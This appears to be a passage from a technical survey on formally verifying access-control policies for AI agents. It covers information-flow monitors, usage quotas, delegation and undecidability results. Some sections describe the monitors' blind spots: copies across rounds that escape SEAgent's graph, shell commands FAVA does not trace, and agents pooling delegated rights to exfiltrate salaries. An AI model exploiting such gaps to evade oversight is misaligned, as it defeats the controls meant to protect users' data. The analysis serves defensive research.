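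The soundness statement guarantees that any permissions the solver grants satisfy every rule on the given graph, but not that the graph is correct. If the language model misses a label or no edge records the copy to report.txt, the path is missing from the graph and the solver cannot detect it. The guarantee also excludes implicit flows and assumes that every relevant action passes through the gateway, that tools never exceed the permissions granted, and that the translated policy and the sanitisers are correct. FAVA treats a shell command as a single destination and does not trace its system calls, so it may miss a copy made inside a script. It also checks only the session so far, so it does not prove anything, before the agent starts, about the sequences of calls the agent might make.

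FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It missed 7 of 638 violations but blocked 69 of 163 harmless cases. On two of the four datasets, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and would have matched FAVA's 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety. Many of FAVA's mistaken blocks may come from a separate rule that stops actions the language model classifies as sensitive or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no violation.

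The best evidence for the path check comes from 35 public test cases for ActPlane, another monitor. FAVA decided all of them correctly, but only 42.9% after Zhang and colleagues removed the data-flow edges. It scored 100% on 190 recorded traces with or without the edges, because the benchmark's evidence had already marked the offending actions. The median check took 0.845 milliseconds, but 521 of the 607 timed graphs had only one or two nodes.

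### SEAgent: patterns for forbidden paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a monitor that lets policy writers specify forbidden paths as patterns. SEAgent keeps a graph of users, agents, tool calls and document databases, with an edge wherever information passes from one to another. One pattern matches any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the email tool, regardless of the steps in between. SEAgent checks the most specific patterns first, applies the first one that matches, and allows the call if none does.

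The labels in this graph belong to tools, and files are not nodes. A pattern that blocks email after any use of copy_file would also stop the agent from copying and sending a brochure. The pattern's author can narrow it by testing the arguments, for example by requiring the source to be salaries.csv, but the pattern then misses a second copy made from report.txt in a later session.

SEAgent also clears its graph and the agent's context after each round to avoid linking unrelated requests. A round begins with a user's request and ends when the agent stops calling tools. A language model selects earlier messages and tool results for the next round, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph. If the agent copies salaries.csv over report.txt in one round and emails report.txt in the next, but the model does not select the copy call, the graph has no path from the copy to the email, even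 though report.txt still contains the salaries.

SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Those tests cover instructions hidden in tool results but do not show whether SEAgent can track a file from one round to the next.

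## Usage limits: comparing policies whose permissions are spent

Many permissions have a quota, a limit on how often an agent may use them. For example, a company may let an agent send a report once or issue three refunds. Quotas make policies harder to compare, because one call can use up a permission that a later call needs. An edit that widens a permission can therefore block a task that used to work.

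### A wider permission that blocks a task

Agenra, the authorization language for agents, keeps permissions in an ordered list of grants. Each grant specifies an action, the resources it covers and a quota. For every call, the monitor counts one use against the first matching grant with uses left, a rule known as first-fit allocation. If there is none, the monitor blocks the call. The record of uses is called the policy's ledger.

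Suppose an agent should delete files A and B once each, and an administrator widens the first grant:

```
old:  1. delete B, once
      2. delete A, once
new:  1. delete A or B, once
      2. delete A, once
```

| Sequence | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | B uses grant 1 and A uses grant 2 | the same |
| A, then B | A uses grant 2 and B uses grant 1 | A uses grant 1, so the monitor blocks B |
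| A, then A | A uses grant 2, so the monitor blocks the second A | the first A uses grant 1 and the second uses grant 2 |

The new policy blocks the legitimate task of deleting A and then B. It also lets the agent delete A twice, which does damage if someone restored the file after the first deletion.

An ordinary subsumption check finds no problem, since both policies cover the same two calls. Progent automatically applies an update that adds no new call, so it would accept this edit if its rules had quotas. Including the usage counters in the comparison does not help either, because for any given counter values, the new policy permits every call the old one permits. But the counters differ after the agent deletes A, when the old ledger shows a use of grant 2 and the new ledger shows a use of grant 1.

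A policy that permits more calls also permits more sequences only if each call changes the state in the same way under both policies. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi proved a result of this kind in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, for policies that only allow or block the steps of a surrounding system. If the new policy is at least as permissive in every state the system can reach under the old one, the system can also reach all those states under the new one. With quotas, the policy also determines which counter a call changes, so the proof no longer applies.

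### Why a better charging rule is not enough

Before the problem arose for AI agents, Barth and Mitchell (2006) studied it in digital music licences, where a player must choose which right to use up each time someone plays a song. In *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, they proved that every algorithm that makes these choices as it goes along sometimes refuses an action under a flexible licence but allows the same action under a stricter one.

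Widening a single-use grant can block a sequence that the narrower grant allowed. Suppose grant 1 covers A or B, and grant 2 covers A or C. Either A-then-B or A-then-C can succeed if the monitor charges the right grant for A, but it has to choose before it knows what comes next. If it charges grant 1, it must block B. If grant 1 had covered only B, the monitor would have charged grant 2 for A, and B could have followed. So widening grant 1 from B to "A or B" loses the sequence A-then-B. If the monitor charges grant 2 instead, widening that grant from C to "A or C" loses A-then-C in the same way.

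The Agenra team reproduced a music example from Barth and Mitchell's work. A licence allows one play of a, b or c, and one play of d by a certain date. The player uses dated rights first. Widening the dated right to cover a or d increases the number of permitted sequences of at most two plays from 11 to 15. However, it rules out playing a and then d, because playing a now uses up the only right that covers d.

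Barth and Mitchell propose either allowing only "well-behaved" licences, for which some algorithm avoids the problem, or letting the player revise earlier charges. In the example with A, B and C, the player could move the charge for A to grant 2 when B arrives. Revising charges would also restore A-then-B in the file example, but the agent could still delete A twice. Agenra instead keeps first-fit allocation and checks each edit to a policy.

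### Safety and preservation are separate requirements

An edit is safe if the new policy allows no forbidden sequence. It preserves existing work if the new policy allows every sequence the old one did, assuming the tools return the same results.

The Agenra team tested edits to the two-grant deletion policy against six legitimate workflows: deleting file A, deleting file B, and deleting both in either order, with one batch call or two separate calls. Deleting a file twice or deleting a third file, C, was forbidden.

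| Edit | Workflows that survive | Admits a forbidden sequence | Preservation certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen grant 1 from B to "A or B" | 4 of 6 | yes | no |
| Add another grant for A at the end | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Raise the quota for B | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Widen grant 2 from A to "A or C" | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Remove the grant for A | 1 of 6 | no | no |
| Reverse the two grants | 6 of 6 | no | yes |

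An administrator needs to check both that an edit is safe and that it preserves every workflow, because adding a grant for A preserves them all but is unsafe, while removing the grant for A is safe but breaks five. A test run would not replace these checks, since a run that deletes B and then A still succeeds after the first edit in the table.

### Matching one ledger with another

Agenra certifies preservation with a simulation, which is a relation between the counter values of the old ledger and those of the new one. The relation must meet two conditions:

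1. It contains the starting pair, in which both ledgers are unused.
2. If it contains a pair (u, v) and the old ledger can charge some call, moving from u to u', then the new ledger can charge the same call, moving from v to v', and the relation contains (u', v').

By induction, the new policy then admits every sequence, of any length, that the old one admits. No such relation exists for the edit that widened grant 1. Each ledger can be written as a pair, (uses of grant 1, uses of grant 2). Both ledgers start at (0, 0), and deleting A takes the old one to (0, 1) and the new one to (1, 0). The old ledger can then charge B but the new one can't, which violates the second condition.

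Putting the wider grant last solves this problem:

```
new:  1. delete A, once
      2. delete A or B, once
```

Now A uses grant 1, which leaves grant 2 for B. The simulation pairs A's old counter with grant 1's new counter, and B's old counter with grant 2's new counter. Each counter is 0 or 1, so the relation has four pairs, and every charge the old ledger can make leads from one of these pairs to another. The edit preserves all the old sequences, but it is not safe because it still allows the agent to delete A twice.

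Three kinds of edit always have a simulation, so Agenra only needs to recognise them:

- **Adding grants at the end.** Calls that the old policy permitted still use the same grants as before.
- **Raising quotas.** The new ledger always has at least as many uses left in each grant. If it charges an earlier grant than the old ledger does, the old ledger had already exhausted that grant, so the new ledger is only spending its extra uses.
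- **Swapping neighbouring grants** that no call can match both of. The order of two such grants never affects which one the monitor charges.

An administrator can combine these edits. For example, suppose a policy has three single-use grants, for "A or B", "A or C" and D, in that order. If the administrator moves D to the front and doubles the quota for "A or B", the new policy still allows every sequence the old one did. The proof checker Lean accepts this combination but rejects a swap of the two grants that share A.

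For other edits to policies with finite quotas, an untrusted Python program proposes a relation, and Lean checks both conditions for every pair and every type of call. If the program finds no certificate, the result is inconclusive, because the program may have run out of its search budget, or a batch call may skip intermediate counter values at which the second condition would fail.

Some resources are unknown when the task starts. For example, a grant may cover sending a report to whatever address the company directory lists for Alice. The certificate has to hold for every possible address, but Lean has to check only finitely many cases, because the result depends on whether a call's recipient equals the stored address. Fields that no grant inspects, such as the message body, can contain anything. The number of cases still grows quickly with the number of unknown resources. One test with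 five unknowns needed 472,392 cases, more than the checker's limit of 200,000. Checking the accepted edits in the same set of tests took a median of 70 to 142 milliseconds.

The guarantee depends on each task starting with unused quotas, calls running one at a time, and the tools and reviewers responding identically under both policies. A failed call still uses up its quota. The guarantee also depends on the Python code that translates policies and runs tools, which Agenra's developers have not proved correct. The application must declare every effect of each tool. In one experiment, the monitor let a batch tool delete more files than its declaration listed.

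### Results on edited policies

The main test used 51 edits, including all 24 orderings of a four-grant policy. A separately written program explored every sequence that each old policy admitted and found that 21 edits preserved them all. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30 that lost a sequence. Sixteen of the 21 were combinations of the three standard edits, and the other five needed a simulation found by search.

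The soundness proof already rules out certificates for harmful edits, unless the trusted code has errors. The 21 certificates are more informative because the method is incomplete and could have failed to certify some of those edits. But the team wrote the edits itself, so the results do not show how often the method would succeed on ordinary policy changes.

A second test made 67 systematic changes to policies and used a bounded search for forbidden sequences and completed tasks:

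| Result of the change | Policies |
|---|---|
| Only a forbidden sequence became possible | 5 |
| Only useful work was lost | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| No difference in the search results | 31 |
| The policy no longer parsed | 7 |

A check for excess permissions alone would have missed the 22 policies that only lost useful work. The 31 unchanged results are weaker evidence, because the search checks only whether some useful sequence exists, so it can miss a policy that loses one workflow but keeps another.

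The team also tested a change to Dyad, an open-source app builder whose developers had raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten per time window. Agenra certified the edit as a quota increase. If each message can go to either of two chats, the old quota allows 63 message sequences and the new one allows 2,047, including all 63. Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after each window, but Agenra's model does neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one window.

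In another experiment, an agent looks up Alice's address and sends her the public part of a report. Raising the lookup quota preserves every sequence that was allowed before and lets the agent check the address again. Raising the email quota also preserves those sequences, but it lets the agent send the public part twice if a reviewer approves both emails. A search through all sequences of at most eight events found the second email. With the original quota, the same search visited 12.3 million nodes in 154 seconds and found no violation. Stopping at six events would have taken 66,575 nodes and less than a second.

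### Finite quotas and unbounded counters

If every quota is finite, the ledger has finitely many states, so a program can always decide both safety and preservation for a finite set of calls. But each additional single-use grant doubles the number of states, as does each labeled file. If permissions can accumulate without limit, the number of states is infinite, and decidability depends on how the rules use the counters.

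| Type of limit | Example rule | Can the agent reach a bad state? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that never come back | Each approval allows one payment, and nobody can renew it | NP-complete |
| Finite, refillable quotas | A payment uses up an approval, and a manager can then give another, but only one at a time | PSPACE-complete |
| Unbounded counters that block a call only when too low | Each delivery adds a permission to pay, and each payment uses one | EXPSPACE-complete if bad means "at least" certain amounts |
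| Two counters that rules can test for zero separately | Start a batch only when no invoices are pending; end it only when no payments are pending | undecidable |

The first three types correspond to Petri nets, a standard model in which tokens represent available resources. Each action removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg, in *Complexity Results for 1-safe Nets*, proved that reachability is PSPACE-complete when no place ever holds more than one token. Esparza and Nielsen (2024), in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets*, report that reachability is NP-complete for nets without cycles, in which tokens can never return to a place they have left.

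**Counters that block only when too low.** A vector addition system is a list of counters and a finite set of vectors. Each action adds one vector to the counters and is blocked only if it would make a counter negative. For the delivery rule, the first counter is the number of unused payment permissions and the second is the number of payments made. A delivery adds (1, 0), and a payment adds (−1, 1).

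Coverability is the question of whether the counters can reach or exceed given values, for example whether the agent can make at least 1,000 payments. It is decidable because larger counters never block an action. A delivery leads from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and can be repeated, so the first counter can grow without limit, and the search replaces its value with ω, which means "as large as needed". A payment then leads from (ω, 0) to (ω, 1) and can also be repeated, which gives (ω, ω), so the agent can make 1,000 payments.

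In an infinite sequence of counter values, some later entry is always at least as large as an earlier one in every counter. The search can stop when the two are equal and replace another counter with ω when they are not. It always halts because there are only finitely many counters to replace. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller found this method. Richard Lipton later proved that coverability needs exponential memory in the worst case, and Charles Rackoff proved that exponential memory is enough.

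A policy with few counters may be much easier to check. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) cites a bound of n^(2^O(d)) on the length of the shortest witness, where d is the number of counters and n is the input size with numbers written in unary, so that 500 takes 500 symbols. For a fixed d, this bound is polynomial in n. When numbers are written in binary, coverability can be PSPACE-hard even if the system is fixed and only the starting and target values vary.

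Checking for exact values is far harder, for example, checking whether the agent can finish with exactly 1,000 payments made and no unused permissions. This question is decidable but Ackermann-complete, so no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the running time.

**Tests for zero.** A rule such as "end the batch only when no payments are pending" blocks a call when a counter is above zero. The argument for coverability then fails, because raising a counter can prevent an action. A policy with two such counters and finitely many phases can encode any computer program, which makes reachability undecidable, according to *New Lower Bounds for Reachability in Vector Addition Systems* (2023).

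The encoding stores a program's variables a, b and c in the first counter as the number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c, so adding 1 to a doubles that number. To double it, the policy repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second until the first is zero, then moves the result back. The zero test stops the agent from leaving the loop early. If the bad state is the one in which the program halts, deciding whether the agent can reach it would solve the halting problem.

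Reachability stays decidable if rules can test only one counter for zero. *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota, 2025) shows that it also stays decidable with tests on several counters if the tests are nested, though the problem is again Ackermann-complete. For example, one rule may require that no payments are pending, and another that neither payments nor invoices are pending, but then no rule may test invoices alone.

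An administrator can also restore decidability by having the monitor limit the number of pending items, which makes the set of states finite. Otherwise, a verifier can ignore the zero tests and treat the calls they protect as permitted. This over-approximation is sound and reduces "at least" questions to ordinary coverability problems. However, the verifier may report a bad sequence that the real policy would block because it ends a batch while payments are still pending.

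**Preservation with unbounded counters.** Even without zero tests, comparing two policies can be harder than checking one. Czerwiński and Hofman (2022), in *Language Inclusion for Boundedly-Ambiguous Vector Addition Systems is Decidable*, note that when a call can change a counter in more than one way, it is undecidable whether two systems admit the same sequences, even with only one counter. If each call has only one possible effect in the new system, a program can decide whether the new system admits every sequence the old one does. The worst-case complexity is again Ackermannian.

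This result covers preservation when every call matches at most one refillable grant. If a call matches two, first-fit allocation draws on the second only when the first is empty, which is an implicit zero test. Even then, raising a quota is safe for existing workflows as long as refills add the same amount under both policies, because every grant in the new ledger still has at least as many uses left. The argument does not rely on an upper limit on the quotas.

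## Delegation and new objects: when permissions themselves change

An agent that starts a sub-agent has to give it some permissions, and an agent that creates a file or an account adds something that the existing rules may not mention. Delegation changes who holds which permission and creation adds to the list of objects, whereas label tracking and usage quotas change a system's state but leave its files and grants fixed. In 1976 three computer scientists proved that no program can always determine whether a permission will eventually spread in a system that freely combines delegation and creation. The question is decidable for less flexible systems, and for one of them it can be answered in linear time.

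### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of current permissions. Each row represents a subject, something that can act, such as an agent. Each column represents an object, such as a file or a tool. Subjects also have columns, because one agent can hold rights over another. The cell (s, o) lists the rights s has over o.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, let the matrix change only through a finite set of commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it performs a fixed list of operations, without loops or branches. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. Two commands are enough for an agent that starts sub-agents and lets them send email:

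```
command START(parent, child)
    create subject child
    enter own into (parent, child)

command DELEGATE(parent, child, tool)
    if own in (parent, child) and
       send in (parent, tool)
    then enter send into (child, tool)
```

If a planner has the right to send with the mail tool, then START(planner, helper) followed by DELEGATE(planner, helper, mail) gives this matrix:

| | planner | helper | mail |
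|---|---|---|---|
| planner | | own | send |
| helper | | | send |

START has no condition, so the helper can start its own sub-agents and pass the right on again. Subjects may issue commands in any order, just as a verifier assumes an agent may make permitted calls in any order.

### The safety question

The safety question is whether a right r can ever leak, meaning that it appears in a cell where it was absent. A leak is not always harmful, since every useful run of DELEGATE leaks the right to send. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix first and asking what the remaining subjects can do. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, this also excludes attacks in which a trusted subject takes part from the analysis. That is a serious problem for agents, because a planted instruction can make a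 trusted agent take part in an attack without its owner's knowledge.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li point out that "absent" has two possible meanings. The 1976 definition checks whether the right was in the cell just before the operation, so an agent's regaining a right it started with and then lost counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li prefer to check the starting matrix, in which case this does not count as a leak. They show that whether a right can leak is undecidable under both definitions.

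### Permissions that run a Turing machine

For any given Turing machine, the proof builds a set of commands that imitates it. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned on one cell at a time. At each step, it writes a symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and selects its next state, based only on its current state and the symbol under the head. Whether such a machine ever enters its final state is undecidable, because this is a form of the halting problem.

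Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell as a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and so does the machine's state, which goes to the subject under the head. The last subject also has a right called `end`. If the tape reads W X Y Z and the machine is in state q with its head on the second cell, the matrix is:

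| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Now take the instruction "in state q on symbol X, write V, move left and enter state p". It becomes this command:

```
command LEFT(a, b)
    if X in (b, b) and q in (b, b) and
       own in (a, b)
    then delete X and q from (b, b)
         enter V into (b, b)
         enter p into (a, a)
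```

In the matrix above, only s₂ has the right q and only s₁ owns s₂, so the command can run in only one way. Afterwards s₂ has V, and s₁ has W and p. A move to the right works in the same way, unless the head is on the last cell. In that case a different command has to lengthen the tape:

```
command EXTEND(a, b)
    if X in (a, a) and q in (a, a) and
       end in (a, a)
    then delete X, q and end from (a, a)
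         enter V into (a, a)
         create subject b
         enter own into (a, b)
         enter blank, p and end into (b, b)
```

Exactly one subject has a state right at any time, and each subject has one symbol, so at most one command can run in any matrix. The permissions therefore change exactly as the tape does. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine enters that state. A program that decided safety would also decide this question for every Turing machine, so no such program exists. (If the machine starts in its final state, nothing leaks, so Tripunitara and Li add a check for this case.)

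The EXTEND command would look ordinary in an agent framework. An agent starts a sub-agent, becomes its owner, gives it the right p and gives up its own right q. If p is permission to use a tool, the command describes an orchestrator that gives a tool to a new sub-agent and ends its own turn.

A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. A single fixed set of commands can simulate such a machine, and no program can determine which starting matrices are safe under those commands. A company therefore can't avoid this problem by choosing one delegation policy and building a verifier for it, unless the policy is simpler than this set of commands.

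Safety is decidable for many real policies. Slides from Purdue University criticise later researchers for citing the undecidability theorem as if it covered every system in which owners share access to their files. An algorithm can decide safety for Graham and Denning's scheme, an early design of this type, in time cubic in the size of the input.

### Which restrictions help

| Restriction on the commands | Can the right ever leak? | What the policy loses |
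|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | nothing |
| No deleting or destroying | undecidable | revocation |
| The same, with at most two conditions per command | undecidable | revocation and longer conditions |
| The same, with at most one condition per command | decidable | also joint tests of ownership and possession |
| One operation per command | NP-complete | creating something and owning it in one step |
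| No creation | PSPACE-complete | new sub-agents, files and accounts |

Banning removal does not make the question decidable, because creation can replace deletion. Instead of overwriting a tape, a policy can write each new version of it into new objects. According to Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo proved that the question stays undecidable even if each command also has at most two conditions, but becomes decidable with one. DELEGATE needs two, to check both that the parent has the right to send and that the parent owns the child.

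This decidable case also gives a cautious check for arbitrary commands. A verifier can ignore every deletion and keep only one condition of each command. Conditions test only for the presence of rights, so these changes can only make more commands possible. If the simplified system never puts the right in a cell that lacked it at the start, the real one never does either. However, the check will raise many false alarms. For example, if only the condition about sending is kept, any agent with the mail tool is treated as able to share it with every other agent.

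The question is easy when each command performs only one operation, because a command that creates a subject cannot also give it rights or an owner. An existing subject can do whatever a new one could, so the verifier has to consider at most one new subject. With g rights, the shortest sequence of steps that leads to a leak has at most g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 steps, where |S| and |O| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. For 3 rights, 4 subjects and 10 objects, that is 166 steps.

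Harrison and colleagues assumed in this proof that deletions never matter. Tripunitara and Li found a counterexample under the 1976 definition. An agent that already has the only right that could leak must lose it before it can regain it. Their corrected proof gives a larger but still polynomial bound. The problem is NP-complete because a single command can test whether k subjects all have rights over each other, which is the clique problem. It can be solved in polynomial time if the commands are fixed and only the matrix varies.

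If no new agents or files can be created, the matrix has finitely many possible contents, so a search through them always ends. The number of possibilities can still be huge. Five agents and 20 files make a matrix of 5 × 25 cells, since agents have columns too, and with three rights there are 2³⁷⁵ possible matrices.

### Take-grant: a test in linear time

The take-grant model allows unlimited creation but fixes the commands in advance. It draws the matrix as a graph, with an arrow from x to y for x's rights over y. Agents can change the graph in four ways:

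- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- Create: x can make a new vertex and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights.

Consider a planner, its worker and an auditor. The inbox is a passive object that can store permissions, and the vault stores the permission to read salaries.csv:

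```
planner --take-->  worker
planner --grant--> inbox
auditor --take-->  inbox
auditor --take-->  vault
vault   --read-->  salaries.csv
```

Can the worker ever read salaries.csv? No arrow leads out of the worker, and the planner's take right seems to let permissions flow only from the worker to the planner. But the agents can reverse the direction by creating something new:

1. The auditor takes the read right from the vault.
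2. The planner creates a note, with take and grant rights over it, and puts the grant right for the note in the inbox.
3. The auditor takes that grant right and uses it to give the note the read right.
4. The planner takes the read right from the note.
5. The worker creates a box, with take and grant rights over it. The planner takes the grant right for the box from the worker and gives the box the read right.
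6. The worker takes the read right from the box.

A verifier can check for islands and bridges instead of searching for this sequence. Agents connected by take or grant arrows, in either direction, form an island, and any right that one of them has can reach all the others. The planner and the worker form one island, and the auditor forms another. A bridge is a path through passive objects that connects agents in different islands. It consists either of take arrows that all point the same way, or of one grant arrow with any take arrows on either side pointing toward it. The path from the planner through the inbox to the auditor is a bridge with one grant arrow and one take arrow.

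The theorem that Bishop restates gives the conditions under which x can obtain a new right over y. Some node s must already have that right. An agent must either be s or be able to reach s along take arrows, as the auditor reaches the vault. Another agent must either be x or be able to follow take arrows to a node with a grant right over x. Islands and bridges must connect these two agents. A program can check these conditions in time linear in the size of the graph.

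If the administrator changes the planner's right over the inbox from grant to take, the worker can never get the read right. The planner and the auditor could then both take permissions from the inbox, but neither could put any in.

The model cannot express conditional delegation, such as handing over a tool only after approval. It also treats the spread of rights separately from the spread of information. If the auditor can write to a file that the planner can read, the auditor can copy the salaries into it without transferring any right. Bishop uses four more rules for these flows.

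### Roles that administrators assign

Many companies attach permissions to roles, such as Drafter or Payer, and let administrators assign people or agents to them. Administrative role-based access control sets rules for these assignments. An administrator might have three:

- Give Reviewer to anyone who has Drafter.
- Remove Drafter from anyone.
- Give Payer to anyone who has Reviewer and does not have Drafter.

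The last rule is meant to stop an agent that drafts invoices from paying them, but an agent that starts as a Drafter can receive the Reviewer role, lose Drafter and then receive Payer. Unlike the commands in the 1976 model, these rules can test for the absence of a right, so removing one role can allow another to be assigned.

Deciding whether a user can reach a given role is PSPACE-complete in general, and NP-complete or polynomial for some restricted classes of rules, according to *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021). The problem is easy when no rule requires a user to lack a role, because removing a role then never helps and a program only has to add roles, as with labels that only rise. It becomes undecidable when roles have parameters with infinitely many possible values, such as Manager(project) in a company that can always start another project.

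A policy may have to be verified before the number of users is known. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) describes a search that works backwards from the forbidden assignment. The search represents sets of states as formulas, so the number of users and roles does not have to be fixed in advance.

### Databases that keep receiving new values

An agent's permissions may depend on a database to which tools keep adding values, such as ticket numbers and addresses. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012) study such systems in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*. A data-centric dynamic system has a database and a finite set of rules that determine which actions may run in the database's current state. An action keeps some facts, adds new ones and may call outside services, which can return values that have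 never occurred before.

Verification is undecidable for these systems in general because, as in the 1976 proof, fresh values can serve as new cells of a tape, with a table that records which cell follows which. It becomes decidable if the system is run-bounded, meaning that the number of different values in any single run is limited, or state-bounded, meaning that only the number of values in the database at any one time is limited.

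If a support agent handles tickets one after another and deletes each ticket number when the ticket is closed, a run can involve infinitely many numbers, but the database never contains more than a few. The system is therefore state-bounded but not run-bounded. If the agent stores every closed ticket, the system is neither state-bounded nor run-bounded.

State-boundedness helps because the rules only check whether values are equal, so renaming all the tickets consistently changes nothing. Suppose ticket numbers are the only values that change and at most three tickets are open at once. One step can involve three old tickets and three new ones. If new tickets reuse the names of closed ones, six names are enough, which reduces the infinite system to a finite one.

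Reusing names limits which properties a program can verify. It can still determine whether the system ever reaches a bad state, because a bad state can be identified from the database at that moment. It can also check that an open ticket eventually gets an answer, since the ticket's number stays in the database while the ticket is open. But it can't check that the agent never reopens a closed ticket, because that ticket and a new one can no longer be told apart in the model. In run-bounded systems, where a service always returns the same result for the same input, a program can also verify properties that refer to deleted values.

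Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a system has either kind of bound, so they give conditions on the rules that guarantee one. However, *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015), which uses a logic of actions and their effects, shows that a program can check whether a system that starts within a particular bound stays within it. The program can search the states within the bound for an action that exceeds it. Verifying properties of bounded systems is EXPTIME-complete in this framework.

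A knowledge and action base adds a class hierarchy. *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2014) combines a fixed description logic terminology with facts about individuals, which actions can change. An action may introduce an individual through a term such as manager(alice), without identifying them. The system may later infer that manager(alice) is bob, so the reasoner must track which names refer to the same individual.

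Earlier decidability results for actions over such knowledge bases assumed that no new individuals arrive. If new individuals can arrive, verification is undecidable even for very simple systems and properties. But it is decidable in exponential time if the actions are weakly acyclic, which means that no new individual can lead, directly or through others, to another new individual of the same kind. An action that gives every agent an assistant violates this condition if assistants are agents too, because it can produce assistant(assistant(planner)) and so on forever. The condition holds if assistants are a separate class that can't have assistants.

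Run-boundedness is enough here as well. *Verification of Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)* (2013) reduces run-bounded systems to finite ones whose size is exponential in the bound and the initial data. The thesis *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) reports that its results for run-bounded systems also hold for state-bounded ones.

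### Delegation that only narrows permissions

Most recent delegation schemes for agents avoid the general safety problem by requiring attenuation, which means that a child never receives a permission its parent lacks. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the basic property. If skill s₁ delegates to s₂, s₂ to s₃, and so on, then

Cap(sₖ) ⊆ Cap(sₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₁),

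where Cap(s) is the set of permissions that s has. The proof is a one-line induction, because each step can only shrink the set. To show that no descendant ever gets a certain permission, a verifier only has to check that the first agent lacks it. The length of the chain makes no difference.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this to five properties of a grant. The child's purpose must be the same as the parent's or narrower. Its data labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller. In the paper's example, an orchestrator summarises confidential contracts and may send results to the user or to internal services. It starts a formatter that may transform and transmit text, but only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to give the formatter an external web address as a destination, the system refuses the grant before the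 formatter's model proposes anything.

The subset test is a subsumption problem. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that reading one customer case is narrower than reading all support records, even though the permissions have different names, and requires each application to define how to compare them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also leaves the general ordering to each domain. Some comparisons, such as those between patterns with backreferences, are undecidable, so the monitor should refuse any grant it cannot verify.

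Limits on quantities must be checked across all of a parent's children together. If a parent has three refunds left and gives each of two children a budget of three, each child is within the parent's limit, but together they can issue six. The Agent Operating System therefore requires the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent has left. It also requires the accounting to be atomic, so that two simultaneous grants cannot both use the same refund.

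The proof about chains also assumes that each agent has one parent. An agent with two parents can combine the permissions it gets from them. If a personnel agent lets a shared helper read salaries.csv and a press agent lets it email outsiders, both grants are attenuated, but the helper can email the salaries to outsiders, which neither parent could do. A verifier must therefore compare the helper with the union of everything its parents may pass on. Shared agents also complicate revocation. VERA, a scheme surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), removes single links from the delegation graph, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path authorises it.

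*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) enforces the subset relation when a parent agent delegates to a child, and no policy rule can widen the child's permissions afterwards. If the parent later loses a permission, the child may still have it. Descendants still never exceed the first agent's original permissions, but they may briefly exceed its current ones. The Agent Operating System limits how long this can last with expiry dates and a maximum delay for revocation, and recommends short-lived grants for risky permissions.

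Under attenuation, a planner that never sends email must still hold the permission to send it in order to delegate that permission to a helper. The planner may also be the agent that reads the most untrusted text. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions" that control which permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside verifier that approves the transfer when the agent cannot judge whether the recipient is trustworthy. In the Agent Operating System, a helper that needs more permissions than its parent has must get a new grant from an independent authority. The induction does not cover such a grant, so the verifier has to treat it as the start of another chain.

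New objects need their own rule, because a parent agent has no explicit permission for a file that its child agent has just created. The simplest solution is to define permissions by folder. A child with access to one folder can then create files only there, and the parent's permission already covers them.

Attenuation limits what each agent may do, but agents may still be able to reach a particular bad state together, for example by passing data to each other. In the Schematic Protection Model, another descendant of the access matrix, safety is decidable if children never have more rights than their parents and there are no cycles in which agent types can create which others. For example, if planners can start helpers, helpers must not be able to start planners.

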